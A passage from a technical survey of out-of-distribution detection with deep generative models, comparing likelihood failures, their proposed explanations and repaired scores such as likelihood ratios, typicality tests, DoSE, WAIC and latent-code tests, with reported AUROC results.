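*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) supports this idea with a model that has no deep network, a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels of CIFAR-10. When its likelihood was used as the score, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.02, worse than the 0.16 of PixelCNN++, a deep autoregressive model. With CelebA as the training set, the Gaussian scored 0.03 and PixelCNN++ 0.15. The failure can therefore occur without a neural network.

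Wang and colleagues also warned that the neat shell is a special case. Proofs that samples concentrate in a typical set cover log-concave distributions and certain stationary random processes, neither of which describes photographs. One could map images to independent Gaussian codes and look for the shell there, but this requires an extremely accurate model. They proposed a less demanding check, which treats the image as a sequence of pixel values:

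1. Predict each value from the earlier ones and subtract the prediction, leaving a residual.
2. Rescale the residuals so that, for ID images, they have equal variance and no correlation with one another.
3. Estimate the correlation $\hat\rho_l$ between residuals $l$ places apart, for several values of $l$ that correspond to vertical steps in the image.
4. Use $D \sum_l \hat\rho_l^2$ as the OOD score. Leftover correlation means that the predictions missed some structure.

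The test raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.02 to 0.95 when the plain Gaussian model supplied the predictions. A model whose likelihood fails completely can still contain the information needed to separate the datasets. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the test scored 0.67, below the 0.77 of the Gaussian's likelihood. The test also depended on low-level differences. When Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, after removing classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, it scored 0.60 with the Gaussian and 0.58 with PixelCNN++. It reached 0.84 only when they applied it to what a VAE had failed to reconstruct.

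### Small estimation errors

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, rejected the typical-set explanation and attributed the failures to the models. Their argument concerns a distribution's support, the set of inputs to which it gives any probability or density. If house numbers had high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, its support would have to overlap with that of the house-number distribution. Zhang and colleagues found this implausible, because they would not expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even with infinitely many samples.

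They also pointed out two awkward consequences of overlap. First, no test can separate overlapping distributions perfectly. This can be harmless, as with the two Gaussians above, which overlap everywhere but can be separated almost without error by distance from the origin. Second, a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than the right one. They treated a published Glow as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 epochs. The second model fitted the samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but its likelihood separated the samples from CelebA's faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

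One objection to the typical set is that it is arbitrary. Suppose a coin with a 75% chance of heads is tossed 100 times independently. The typical set consists of sequences with about 75 heads and excludes the all-heads sequence, even though that sequence is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. If a set qualifies by being small and probable, the new set qualifies better, and the removed sequence becomes an outlier for no good reason.

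The typical set is special in that its members are nearly equally probable, but Zhang and colleagues saw no reason why OOD detection should require this. Whether a sequence of all heads should be flagged as OOD depends on what else could have produced it, and it would be very suspicious if the alternative were a two-headed coin. Comparing the sequence's probability under each coin is again the ideal likelihood ratio, which requires an assumption about the OOD inputs.

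Zhang and colleagues proved that OOD detection requires some assumption about the OOD data. For essentially any score based on the training distribution, there are OOD distributions on which it does no better than chance. For example, take samples from a standard 3,072-dimensional Gaussian and move them all onto a single line through the origin, keeping each sample's distance from the origin the same. The new distribution is very different, but its log-likelihoods under the original Gaussian have exactly the same distribution as before, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can detect the change.

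To explain the failures on images, they showed that a small estimation error would be enough. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to a million images and zero probability to 10,000 OOD images. If a model moves 1% of the total probability from the genuine images to the OOD ones, each OOD image has probability $10^{-6}$ and each genuine image has $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, so every OOD image is more likely than every genuine one. Yet the average negative log-likelihood of genuine images rises only from 13.816 to 13.826 nats. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the ranking. The model would then generate an OOD image only once in 10,000 samples, and the error would hardly change the usual measures of quality.

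The example works only if there are far fewer possible OOD images than ID images. Zhang and colleagues thought this plausible for SVHN and MNIST, because there are many more ways to fill an image with texture than to make it smooth. They also suggested that training leaves such errors in place because maximum likelihood penalizes a model severely for missing real data but only mildly for spreading some probability elsewhere. They then trained PixelCNN++ with an added penalty on the likelihood of OOD images. This lowered the likelihood of OOD images without reducing that of ID images, so equally good models without the fault exist, but ordinary training does not find them.

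### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argued that better density estimation would not be enough for reliable out-of-distribution detection, because a density depends on the chosen coordinates as well as the data. Under the change-of-variables formula, which normalizing flows use to compute likelihood, an invertible transformation of the inputs lowers the density where it stretches space and raises it where it compresses space.

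Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that every value has density 1. If the camera stores $x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2x)$. A pixel with $x = 0.1$ now has density 5, and one with $x = 0.9$ has density 0.56. The density at the dark pixel is now nine times the density at the bright one, even though the scene is the same and squaring loses no information.

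Le Lan and Dinh proved that such changes can produce almost any ranking. Take a data density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, and any continuous positive score $s(x)$ that stays above some minimum. There is then an invertible change of coordinates under which the density at each point equals $s(x)$. Their construction changes only the last coordinate, replacing $x_D$ with

$$\int_0^{x_D} \frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt .$$

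If a change of coordinates scales volume at $x$ by $p_X(x)/s(x)$, the original density $p_X(x)$ cancels and the new density is $s(x)$. Another choice of coordinates makes the density uniform, so a likelihood threshold and a typicality test both treat every point alike. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can provably swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mapping the data to a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't guarantee that outliers end up in low-density regions.

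One example uses ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a colour cube with sides of 10 units. About one in a thousand is white, and the whites fill a cube with sides of 1 unit. White pixels are a thousand times rarer but occupy a thousandth of the volume, so they have the same density as black ones. A detector using the exact density would therefore not flag the white pixels as anomalies, although a human viewer would.

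One suggestion is to score inputs by the ratio of two densities, because the volume correction from a change of coordinates cancels. The second density must describe the expected anomalies, so this method also requires an assumption about them. Bishop's rule, which flags low-density inputs, tacitly assumes that novel inputs are uniformly distributed, and whether they are depends on the choice of coordinates.

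These theorems show what is possible in some coordinates. They do not predict where detection will fail in ordinary pixel coordinates, which were not chosen to mislead a detector. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledged that the theorems also do not apply directly to models such as PixelCNN that assign probabilities to discrete pixel values. However, the choice of how to divide inputs into discrete values is also arbitrary.

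### Local pixel correlations

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the internal workings of flow networks to find out why they assign high density to unfamiliar images. A model that does not reach the maximum training likelihood places some probability away from the training images. The training likelihood does not depend on which other images receive that probability, so the architecture largely determines where it goes.

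"Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data" reports that flows with coupling layers learn to predict pixels from their neighbours. In a coupling layer, a network sees half of the pixels and uses them to shift and scale the hidden half. Large scales raise the volume term of the likelihood, but they also enlarge the latent code, which lowers its density, unless the shift first cancels most of each pixel's value. Training therefore teaches the network to predict the hidden pixels and subtract the prediction. In a common design, hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict a hidden pixel from those around it. For example, a hidden pixel surrounded by black ones is probably black.

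Predicting hidden pixels from visible ones works on almost any picture. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST's clothing predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits just as easily. The model's scales were largest in backgrounds and patches of even colour, and larger scales raise the likelihood, so smooth, simple images get the highest likelihood. The edges of the digits were also visible in the latent codes, which should have looked like noise.

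Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism when they hid the top or bottom half of the image. The first layer of a three-layer flow trained on FashionMNIST predicted the hidden half poorly, but the next two layers reproduced it almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits. A network that has seen only clothing can't work out the top of a digit from its lower half, so they concluded that the first layer encodes information about one half in the other, where the next layer uses it.

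Changing the architecture changed the results, which is better evidence than the visualisations alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks that compute scales and shifts, the flow became better at detecting MNIST. Training on high-level features from another network, instead of on pixels, also improved detection. In 2020, Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which are suited to local patterns, with fully connected ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, this improved detection on the problematic pairs but worsened the likelihoods. Flows have the capacity to tell the datasets apart, since Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to give high likelihood to one dataset and low likelihood to another.

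The coupling-layer mechanism can't fully explain these high likelihoods. Kim and Yoon used ResFlow, a flow without coupling layers, and its likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of only 0.026. Reliance on local correlations may be a more general cause, since Wang and colleagues' multivariate Gaussian uses only pixel averages and correlations and fails in the same way.

### High density on few dimensions

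In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) asked how a model can give house numbers higher density than photographs but never generate house numbers. Their answer uses local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data can vary around a point. A circle on a plane has intrinsic dimension 1, although each point has two coordinates. Similarly, images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and the surfaces for simple images have fewer dimensions than those for complex ones.

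Their illustration is a three-dimensional model with two well-separated Gaussian clusters. The ID cluster has width $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny width $\varepsilon$ in the third. The OOD cluster has width $\sigma$ in only one direction and receives a tiny share $\delta$ of the probability. The ratio of the densities at their centres is

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD centre})}{p(\text{ID centre})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon} .$$

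With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the density at the OOD centre is a thousand times that at the in-distribution centre, but only one sample in a million comes from the OOD cluster. More generally, the probability in a small ball around a point grows roughly as the radius raised to the power of the intrinsic dimension.

Differences in volume explain why the OOD images that receive high likelihood are simpler than the training data. More complex images occupy a larger volume, so if a model gave them high density, their total probability would be substantial and the model would generate them. Simpler images occupy so little volume that they can have high density and still have almost no total probability.

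The resulting detector flags an input if its likelihood is below one threshold or its estimated intrinsic dimension is below another. For a normalizing flow, the estimate uses the Jacobian of the map from latent code to image, the matrix that describes how small changes in the code change the image. The estimated dimension is the number of singular values of this matrix above a cutoff $\tau$, since tiny singular values correspond to directions in which the model barely varies. For a diffusion model, the method adds slight noise to the image many times and uses the network to compute the gradient of the log density at each noisy copy. These gradients point back towards the surface, so subtracting the number of independent directions among them from the dimension of the image space gives an estimate of the surface's dimension. Kamkari and colleagues chose $\tau$ by matching the estimates on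 80 training images to those of a simpler method. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the flow's AUROC was 0.936 with the matched cutoff and 0.730 with a fixed $\tau$ of $10^{-10}$.

| Training data and OOD data | Flow: likelihood | Flow: both thresholds | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST, Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
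| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The detector corrects the well-known failures of likelihood without losing accuracy where likelihood already works. It adds little for near-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the flow's AUROC rose only from 0.521 to 0.562.

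The figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. It uses two thresholds, and many pairs of thresholds produce the same false-alarm rate. Kamkari and colleagues computed the AUROC from the best pair at each rate. Finding that pair requires OOD data, which a deployed detector would not have. Choosing the best pair also means the result can't be worse than likelihood alone, because one can always set the dimension threshold so low that it rejects nothing.

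The detector also requires a lot of computation. Flows such as Glow are designed to make the determinant of the Jacobian easy to compute, but finding the singular values requires the whole matrix. For one CIFAR-10 image, that matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million, and the computation needed for a full decomposition grows with the cube of the dimension. In a continuous flow, even the likelihood takes many network evaluations, which *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes as a major concern. Kamkari and colleagues kept the likelihood computation manageable for their diffusion models by using 25 solver steps and 25 random probes per step. These probes estimate the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal, which is all the likelihood calculation needs from the matrix, but they don't give its singular values.

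*A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) reports that the original diffusion estimator needs computation proportional to $KF + D^2K$, where $K$ is the number of noisy copies and $F$ is the computation for one network call. The recommended $K$ is $4D$, which means 12,288 network calls for a CIFAR-10 image and 786,432 for a 256 by 256 colour image. The paper also proposes FLIPD, an estimator that needs less computation.

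### Compatible and conflicting explanations

The entropy identity is compatible with most of the other explanations because it only splits a likelihood into two parts. Low intrinsic dimension is an extreme form of low entropy, since a distribution's entropy falls without limit as it becomes thinner in some direction. Local pixel correlations explain why the KL term is modest for SVHN, as a model that predicts pixels from their neighbours does so nearly as well on SVHN as on its training images. The coordinate argument also fits, because re-expressing the inputs leaves every KL divergence unchanged and so can change the likelihood gap only through the entropies.

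Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model would fail. Under the typical-set account, it could, because the true training distribution may give OOD images high density. Le Lan and Dinh likewise assumed a true density that is positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues and Kamkari and colleagues instead assumed that in-distribution and OOD images do not overlap, so a perfect model would give OOD images zero density. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argued that a perfect model can fail, but conceded that the KL term in their argument would be infinite without overlap. Since nobody observes infinitely low likelihoods, they accepted that model misfit may be part of the problem.

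Le Lan and Dinh replied that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the supports overlap. That is true, but the resulting density can be far too low to matter. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and an image of a house number is at a distance of 10 from the nearest photograph the distribution could produce. Noise with standard deviation 0.01 would then give the house number a log density about 500,000 nats below the photograph's.

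Kamkari and colleagues thought one of their results counted against poor model fit as the explanation. They compared OOD images with samples generated by the model, which follow the model's density exactly by definition. Likelihood did even worse than it had with real ID images, with an AUROC of 0.014 for the CIFAR-10 flow's samples against SVHN. This shows that likelihood can fail even when the density is exactly right for the ID data. But it doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because the faulty model in their million-image example would also give its own typical samples lower probability than the OOD images. The two accounts describe much the same error, a small amount of probability packed into a very small region.

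A model's likelihoods can't establish what the true density is. Wang and colleagues treated a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and made outliers by setting half of its latent code to zero, which gave them higher density than ordinary samples. They then trained PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, which learns an unnormalised density, on 80,000 of the VAE's samples. Both models generally scored the outliers higher, but the energy-based model's scores for outliers and ordinary samples overlapped much more than the true densities did. Wang and colleagues attributed this overlap to the model's built-in biases, which outweigh the data in regions with no training examples.

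The choice of model can reverse the ranking. When Kamkari and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST and used Omniglot as the OOD dataset, their flow had an AUROC of 0.085 and their diffusion model had one of 0.952. The data were the same apart from a slight difference in image size, so the entropies of the datasets can hardly explain the reversal. Most of it must come from how each model fits the two datasets.

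## Repaired likelihood scores and tests on the latent code

The ideal OOD score is the ratio of OOD density to ID density. Using likelihood alone amounts to treating the numerator as constant. Several repairs replace that constant with a more realistic density. Others keep a single model and flag any unusually high or low likelihood, or examine the latent code instead.

### Ratios against a background model

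Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, obtained the second density by damaging the training data. They assumed that every input has a background part, which looks much the same in other kinds of data, and a semantic part with patterns specific to the training data. In a FashionMNIST picture of a shoe, the black surround is background. If the parts are independent, the likelihood is the product of a background term and a semantic term, and the background can dominate. Their score, written so that higher means more likely OOD, is

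$$S(x) = \log p_0(x) - \log p(x) ,$$

where $p$ is the ordinary model and $p_0$ is a background model with the same architecture. To train $p_0$, they changed each value in the training inputs with probability $\mu$, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, to a different value picked at random. This destroys most detailed patterns but leaves the overall statistics roughly intact. In an autoregressive model the score adds up value by value. Where both models predict the next value with probability 0.4, the two terms cancel. Where the ordinary model reaches 0.8 and the background model stays at 0.4, the score falls by $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats.

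The method came from a medical problem. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA will be given DNA from many species that were unknown when it was trained. Ren and colleagues built a test with ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 as ID data and 60 classes discovered after 2016 as OOD data. They cut the genomes into pieces of 250 letters and trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict each letter from the earlier ones.

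The LSTM's likelihood gave an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and is a poor indicator of novelty. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers, but it was still a weak detector, with a false positive rate of 47% at a true positive rate of 80%. Bacteria that were genetically further from the training classes were easier to detect.

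The gains were much larger on images. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In the FashionMNIST experiment, the share of black pixels had a 0.85 correlation with an image's likelihood, so there was a large background effect to cancel.

The ratio requires a second trained model and a good value for $\mu$. Ren and colleagues chose $\mu$ using OOD data from sources other than the test set: images of letters for FashionMNIST, greyscale photographs for CIFAR-10, and 60 classes of bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the genomes. They also showed that simulated OOD data can be used instead. The background cancels only if the two models describe it equally well, and training does not ensure this.

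### A fine-tuned language model and its base

For text, a suitable second model often exists already. Developers commonly take a base language model, trained on a vast range of writing, and fine-tune it on a narrower collection. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used the base model as the background:

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) .$$

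The assumption is that OOD inputs are ordinary language from outside the specialised collection. This is a far narrower assumption than a uniform distribution over character strings, nearly all of which are gibberish.

Likelihood alone can fail on text as badly as on images. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on newsgroup posts and tested it on much shorter sentences from film reviews. With the 7-billion-parameter version, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 and the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. Length is the likely cause, because every extra word multiplies the likelihood by another probability below one. A 20-word sentence therefore usually gets a higher likelihood than a 200-word post, regardless of topic. Both models in the ratio score the same text, so most of this effect cancels.

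Requests to voice assistants and similar systems were a harder test because the ID and OOD examples differed only in what the user wanted. On the SNIPS dataset of such requests, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.993. On CLINC150, which has 150 known types of request, the ratio's AUROC was only 0.917, while a method that used the class labels reached 0.982.

The ratio can do worse than likelihood when the assumption about OOD text is wrong, as happened with spam text messages. After fine-tuning on legitimate messages only, the ratio detected spam in the Enron email collection with an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.721 for likelihood. On text messages, the ratio scored 0.866 and likelihood 0.960. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the base model also assigns their messages low probability. Fine-tuning the numerator on spam raised the AUROC to 1.000, but the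 detector was then trained on the kind of OOD data it is meant to detect.

The ratio also performed poorly on short questions. For MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio on the question alone had an AUROC of only 0.130 at separating mathematical problems from general yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues let the tuned model answer first, since it tends to answer unfamiliar questions with needless arithmetic or repetition, and computed the ratio on the answer. The best version for MetaMath used the probability of the answer given the question and scored 0.751. For a legal model, the same version scored 0.131 on the yes-or-no questions, while the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.888. Only the answer-alone ratio stayed above 0.5 in all their tests, and its score for MetaMath was as low as 0.614.

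### Input complexity

A file compressor can also serve as the background model. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues noticed that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave its highest likelihoods to blank images and its lowest to random noise, with other datasets in between, ordered roughly by visual complexity. To test the link between complexity and likelihood, they took images of random pixels, averaged them over larger and larger blocks, and enlarged the results to the original size. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew.

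They then measured complexity as the size of the image file after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. Across a dozen datasets, its correlation with log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Using the compressed size in place of the likelihood would therefore have given nearly the same detector. Their correction subtracts it:

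$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x) ,$$

with $L(x)$ the compressed size in bits per dimension. A compressor that needs $b$ bits for an image implicitly gives it probability $2^{-b}$, so this is again a log-likelihood ratio. Suppose a photograph costs 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, while a house number costs 2.4 and 2.6. Likelihood alone ranks the house number as more familiar. The corrected scores are −1.0 and −0.2, which rank it as less familiar, because the model's advantage over a general-purpose compressor is smaller.

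With FLIF, an efficient image compressor, the correction raised Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. Detection of near-OOD data improved less. Against CIFAR-100, Glow went from 0.582 to 0.736 and PixelCNN++ from 0.526 to 0.535. Even the 0.736 is inflated, because Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the model's training images. By the same measure, CIFAR-10's own test images scored 0.618, whereas a detector that generalised perfectly would give 0.5.

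The correction needs no second network and has nothing to tune beyond the choice of compressor. But the compressor must suit the data, and a suitable one may not exist for data such as readings from an unusual sensor. The correction also assumes that the model's and the compressor's bit counts vary over similar ranges, which turned out to be false for variational autoencoders.

### Repairs for variational autoencoders

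In *Likelihood Regret* (2020), Xiao, Yan and Amit trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and retested both kinds of ratio. The background-model ratio scored 0.265 on SVHN. The complexity correction with PNG compression scored 0.912 on SVHN but only 0.032 on random noise, which plain likelihood detects perfectly. The VAE gave noise 5.98 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 images 4.12, a gap of 1.86, whereas Glow's gap was 5.33. Because noise hardly compresses, subtracting its file size more than cancelled the VAE's small gap.

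Their alternative measures how much the VAE could improve its account of one particular input. Write $\tau(x)$ for the mean and variance that the encoder outputs for $x$, and $\mathcal{L}(x;\tau)$ for the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood. The steps are:

1. Compute the bound with the trained encoder's output $\tau^*(x)$.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder, or $\tau$ directly, by gradient steps that raise the bound for this input alone, arriving at $\hat\tau(x)$.
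3. Take the improvement as the score:

$$S(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\hat\tau(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x;\tau^*(x)) .$$

The trained encoder should already be close to the best choice for a familiar input, leaving little to gain. Likelihood regret raised the AUROC from 0.201 to 0.988 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and from 0.193 to 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It reached only 0.714 with CelebA as the OOD data.

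The method must adjust only the encoder. When Xiao and colleagues also adjusted the decoder, the AUROC against SVHN fell to 0.195, because an adjustable decoder can fit any single image, whether or not it resembles the training data. The method therefore relies on the narrow latent code of a VAE, which flows and autoregressive models lack. The extra optimisation took up to 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating the likelihood.

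A VAE with several layers of latent variables offers another ratio that needs no outside model. The lower layers of such a hierarchy tend to hold local detail and the upper layers more abstract content. Jakob Havtorn and colleagues proposed a score of this kind in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021):

$$S(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual bound, for which the encoder supplies all the latent variables. For $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ the encoder supplies only those above layer $k$, and the model fills in the lower ones from its own prior, as it would when generating an image. A large difference means that the VAE can describe the input only by copying its fine detail through the lower layers. This score avoids the dominance of low-level features in the likelihood if the upper layers have learned something useful and $k$ is well chosen. A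 deep hierarchy without such a score does not solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues noted that an earlier VAE with many latent layers had only slightly reduced the problem with likelihood, and that it estimated likelihoods much less well.

### Typicality and density of states

If house numbers have too high a likelihood, one can flag them for exactly that. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the idea of the typical set into a test for a batch of $M$ inputs:

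$$S(x_1,\dots,x_M) = \left| -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(x_m) - \hat H \right| .$$

$\hat H$ is an estimate of the model's entropy, for which they used the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. This gave markedly better detection than using samples from the model, the more obvious choice. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew batches of size $M$ from held-out ID data and took a high quantile of the resulting scores.

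The test works with any model that has a computable likelihood, and it needs no OOD data. Large batches make it much more sensitive, since averaging over 25 independent inputs reduces the standard deviation to a fifth. Testing a single input means setting $M=1$, which loses that advantage.

The test also has a hole that no amount of training can close. Under a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, the log density of a vector $z$ is

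$$\log p(z) = -\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i^2 ,$$

and the average of $\sum z_i^2$ over genuine samples is $D$. Now take the vector whose entries are all 1. Its sum of squares is exactly $D$, so its log density is exactly the average and its OOD score is zero, lower than that of almost any real sample. Yet it looks nothing like noise. If the Gaussian is centred on a mid-grey image, this vector is a uniform square in a lighter grey. Any other vector of length $\sqrt D$ also passes, including one with a single entry of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros.

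Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledged that, more generally, the test can miss OOD data whose typical set lies inside the model's. They added that a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which leaves more room for such data.

One number leaves a lot of room for coincidence, so Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined several. Their method, DoSE, borrows its name from statistical physics, where a density of states counts how many configurations share the same energy. In the same way, it estimates how often the training data produce a given value of a statistic such as the log-likelihood. For a flow, the statistics $T_j$ are the log-likelihood, the log density of the latent code and the log volume change. DoSE smooths the training values of each into a one-dimensional density $\hat q_j$ and scores an input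 by

$$S(x) = -\sum_j \log \hat q_j(T_j(x)) .$$

An input scores high if any of its statistics is rare, whether too high or too low. This can detect a house-number image whose latent density is ordinary but whose volume term is not. DoSE needs neither labels nor OOD examples and can use any trained model. The sum treats the statistics as independent, although for a flow the log-likelihood is the other two added together. A latent code of all ones also has an ordinary latent density, so only the volume term could reveal that it is OOD.

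### Disagreement in an ensemble

Training several models from different random starting points gives another signal, since they may agree about familiar inputs and differ about unfamiliar ones. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used five such models and a quantity from statistics called the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). With the sign reversed to make it an OOD score, it is

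$$S(x) = \operatorname{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] ,$$

where the variance and the mean are over the models. Unlike a plain average of densities, this score counts the variance against an input directly. Cancelling SVHN's advantage of about 2,290 nats under Glow requires a standard deviation of only about 48 nats between models.

Choi and colleagues could not fully explain why WAIC worked. When they fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to Gaussian data, WAIC still scored the origin as the most familiar point, although samples almost never fall there. By this reasoning, WAIC should not have detected SVHN, but with Glow models it did. It also outperformed a test of how far the latent code lies from the shell of radius 55.4 where codes should be. That shell was a poor reference because the Glow models mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with average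 radii between 42 and 54.

WAIC performed poorly in later tests. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.221 for FashionMNIST against MNIST with five PixelCNN++ models. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, got 0.541 on that pair with VAEs, and 0.293 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, a direction in which likelihood usually works. On the same two tests, typicality scored 0.482 and 0.395, and the background ratio scored 0.617 and 0.570.

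They proposed measuring disagreement without the mean. If $w_m$ is the share of model $m$ in the summed likelihood of all models, then $1/\sum_m w_m^2$ is an effective number of models. It equals 5 if five models give the input the same likelihood and approaches 1 if one model's likelihood is much larger than the rest. A value near 1 suggests an OOD input. This score reached 0.921 and 0.814 on the two tests when they sampled both encoders and decoders from an approximate Bayesian posterior. The baselines are also unstable. Plain likelihood scored 0.557 on FashionMNIST against MNIST with their VAE and 0.201 with the VAE of Xiao and colleagues.

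### Signal in the Noise

A flow should map ID images to codes that look like Gaussian noise. Because the Gaussian density of a code depends only on its norm, Bomatter and colleagues test the individual entries instead. Under a standard Gaussian, the 3,072 entries of one latent code are independent draws from the same bell curve, so a single image provides a large sample for a statistical test. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), runs a continuous flow backwards from the image to its code $z$ and computes two statistics.

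The Anderson–Darling statistic tests whether the entries follow the bell curve. After sorting them so that $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(D)}$, it is

$$S_{\text{AD}} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln \Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big] ,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. A wrong mean, a wrong variance or a distorted shape all increase it. Sorting discards the order of the entries, though, so $S_{\text{AD}}$ can't detect patterns such as stripes.

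For these, SITN computes the power spectrum of the code, which gives the strength of each frequency in it, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean:

$$S_{\text{CV}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{PSD}}}{\mu_{\text{PSD}}} .$$

In theory, this ratio is 1 for independent normal entries. Correlations between entries concentrate power at some frequencies and raise it. Multiplying the whole code by a constant leaves $S_{\text{CV}}$ unchanged, so $S_{\text{AD}}$ has to detect a code that is merely too close to the origin.

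The all-ones vector fails both tests. With $D = 3{,}072$, its Anderson–Darling statistic is about 3,114, while real noise averages about 1. All its power is at frequency zero, which makes $S_{\text{CV}}$ equal to $\sqrt{3071}$, or about 55.4. A real noise vector with its entries sorted would pass the typicality test and $S_{\text{AD}}$ but fail $S_{\text{CV}}$. A code whose second half repeats the first half with random changes of sign would usually pass both $S_{\text{AD}}$ and $S_{\text{CV}}$, because its entries depend on one another but are uncorrelated. Bomatter and colleagues accept that no single test detects every kind of dependence.

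To combine the statistics, they convert each into the fraction of a calibration set of ID images with a lower or equal value, and take the larger fraction:

$$S_{\text{SITN}} = \max\big(\hat F_{\text{AD}}(S_{\text{AD}}),\ \hat F_{\text{CV}}(S_{\text{CV}})\big) .$$

An image whose code exceeds 60% of the calibration set on one statistic and 99% on the other scores 0.99. Flagging everything above 0.95 would give too many false alarms, because each ID image has two chances to exceed that threshold. If the statistics were independent, the false alarm rate would be $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the calibration set in half. They use one half to compute the two fractions and the other to estimate the distribution of $S_{\text{SITN}}$.

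For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a calibration set of $n$ images, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true rate is at most

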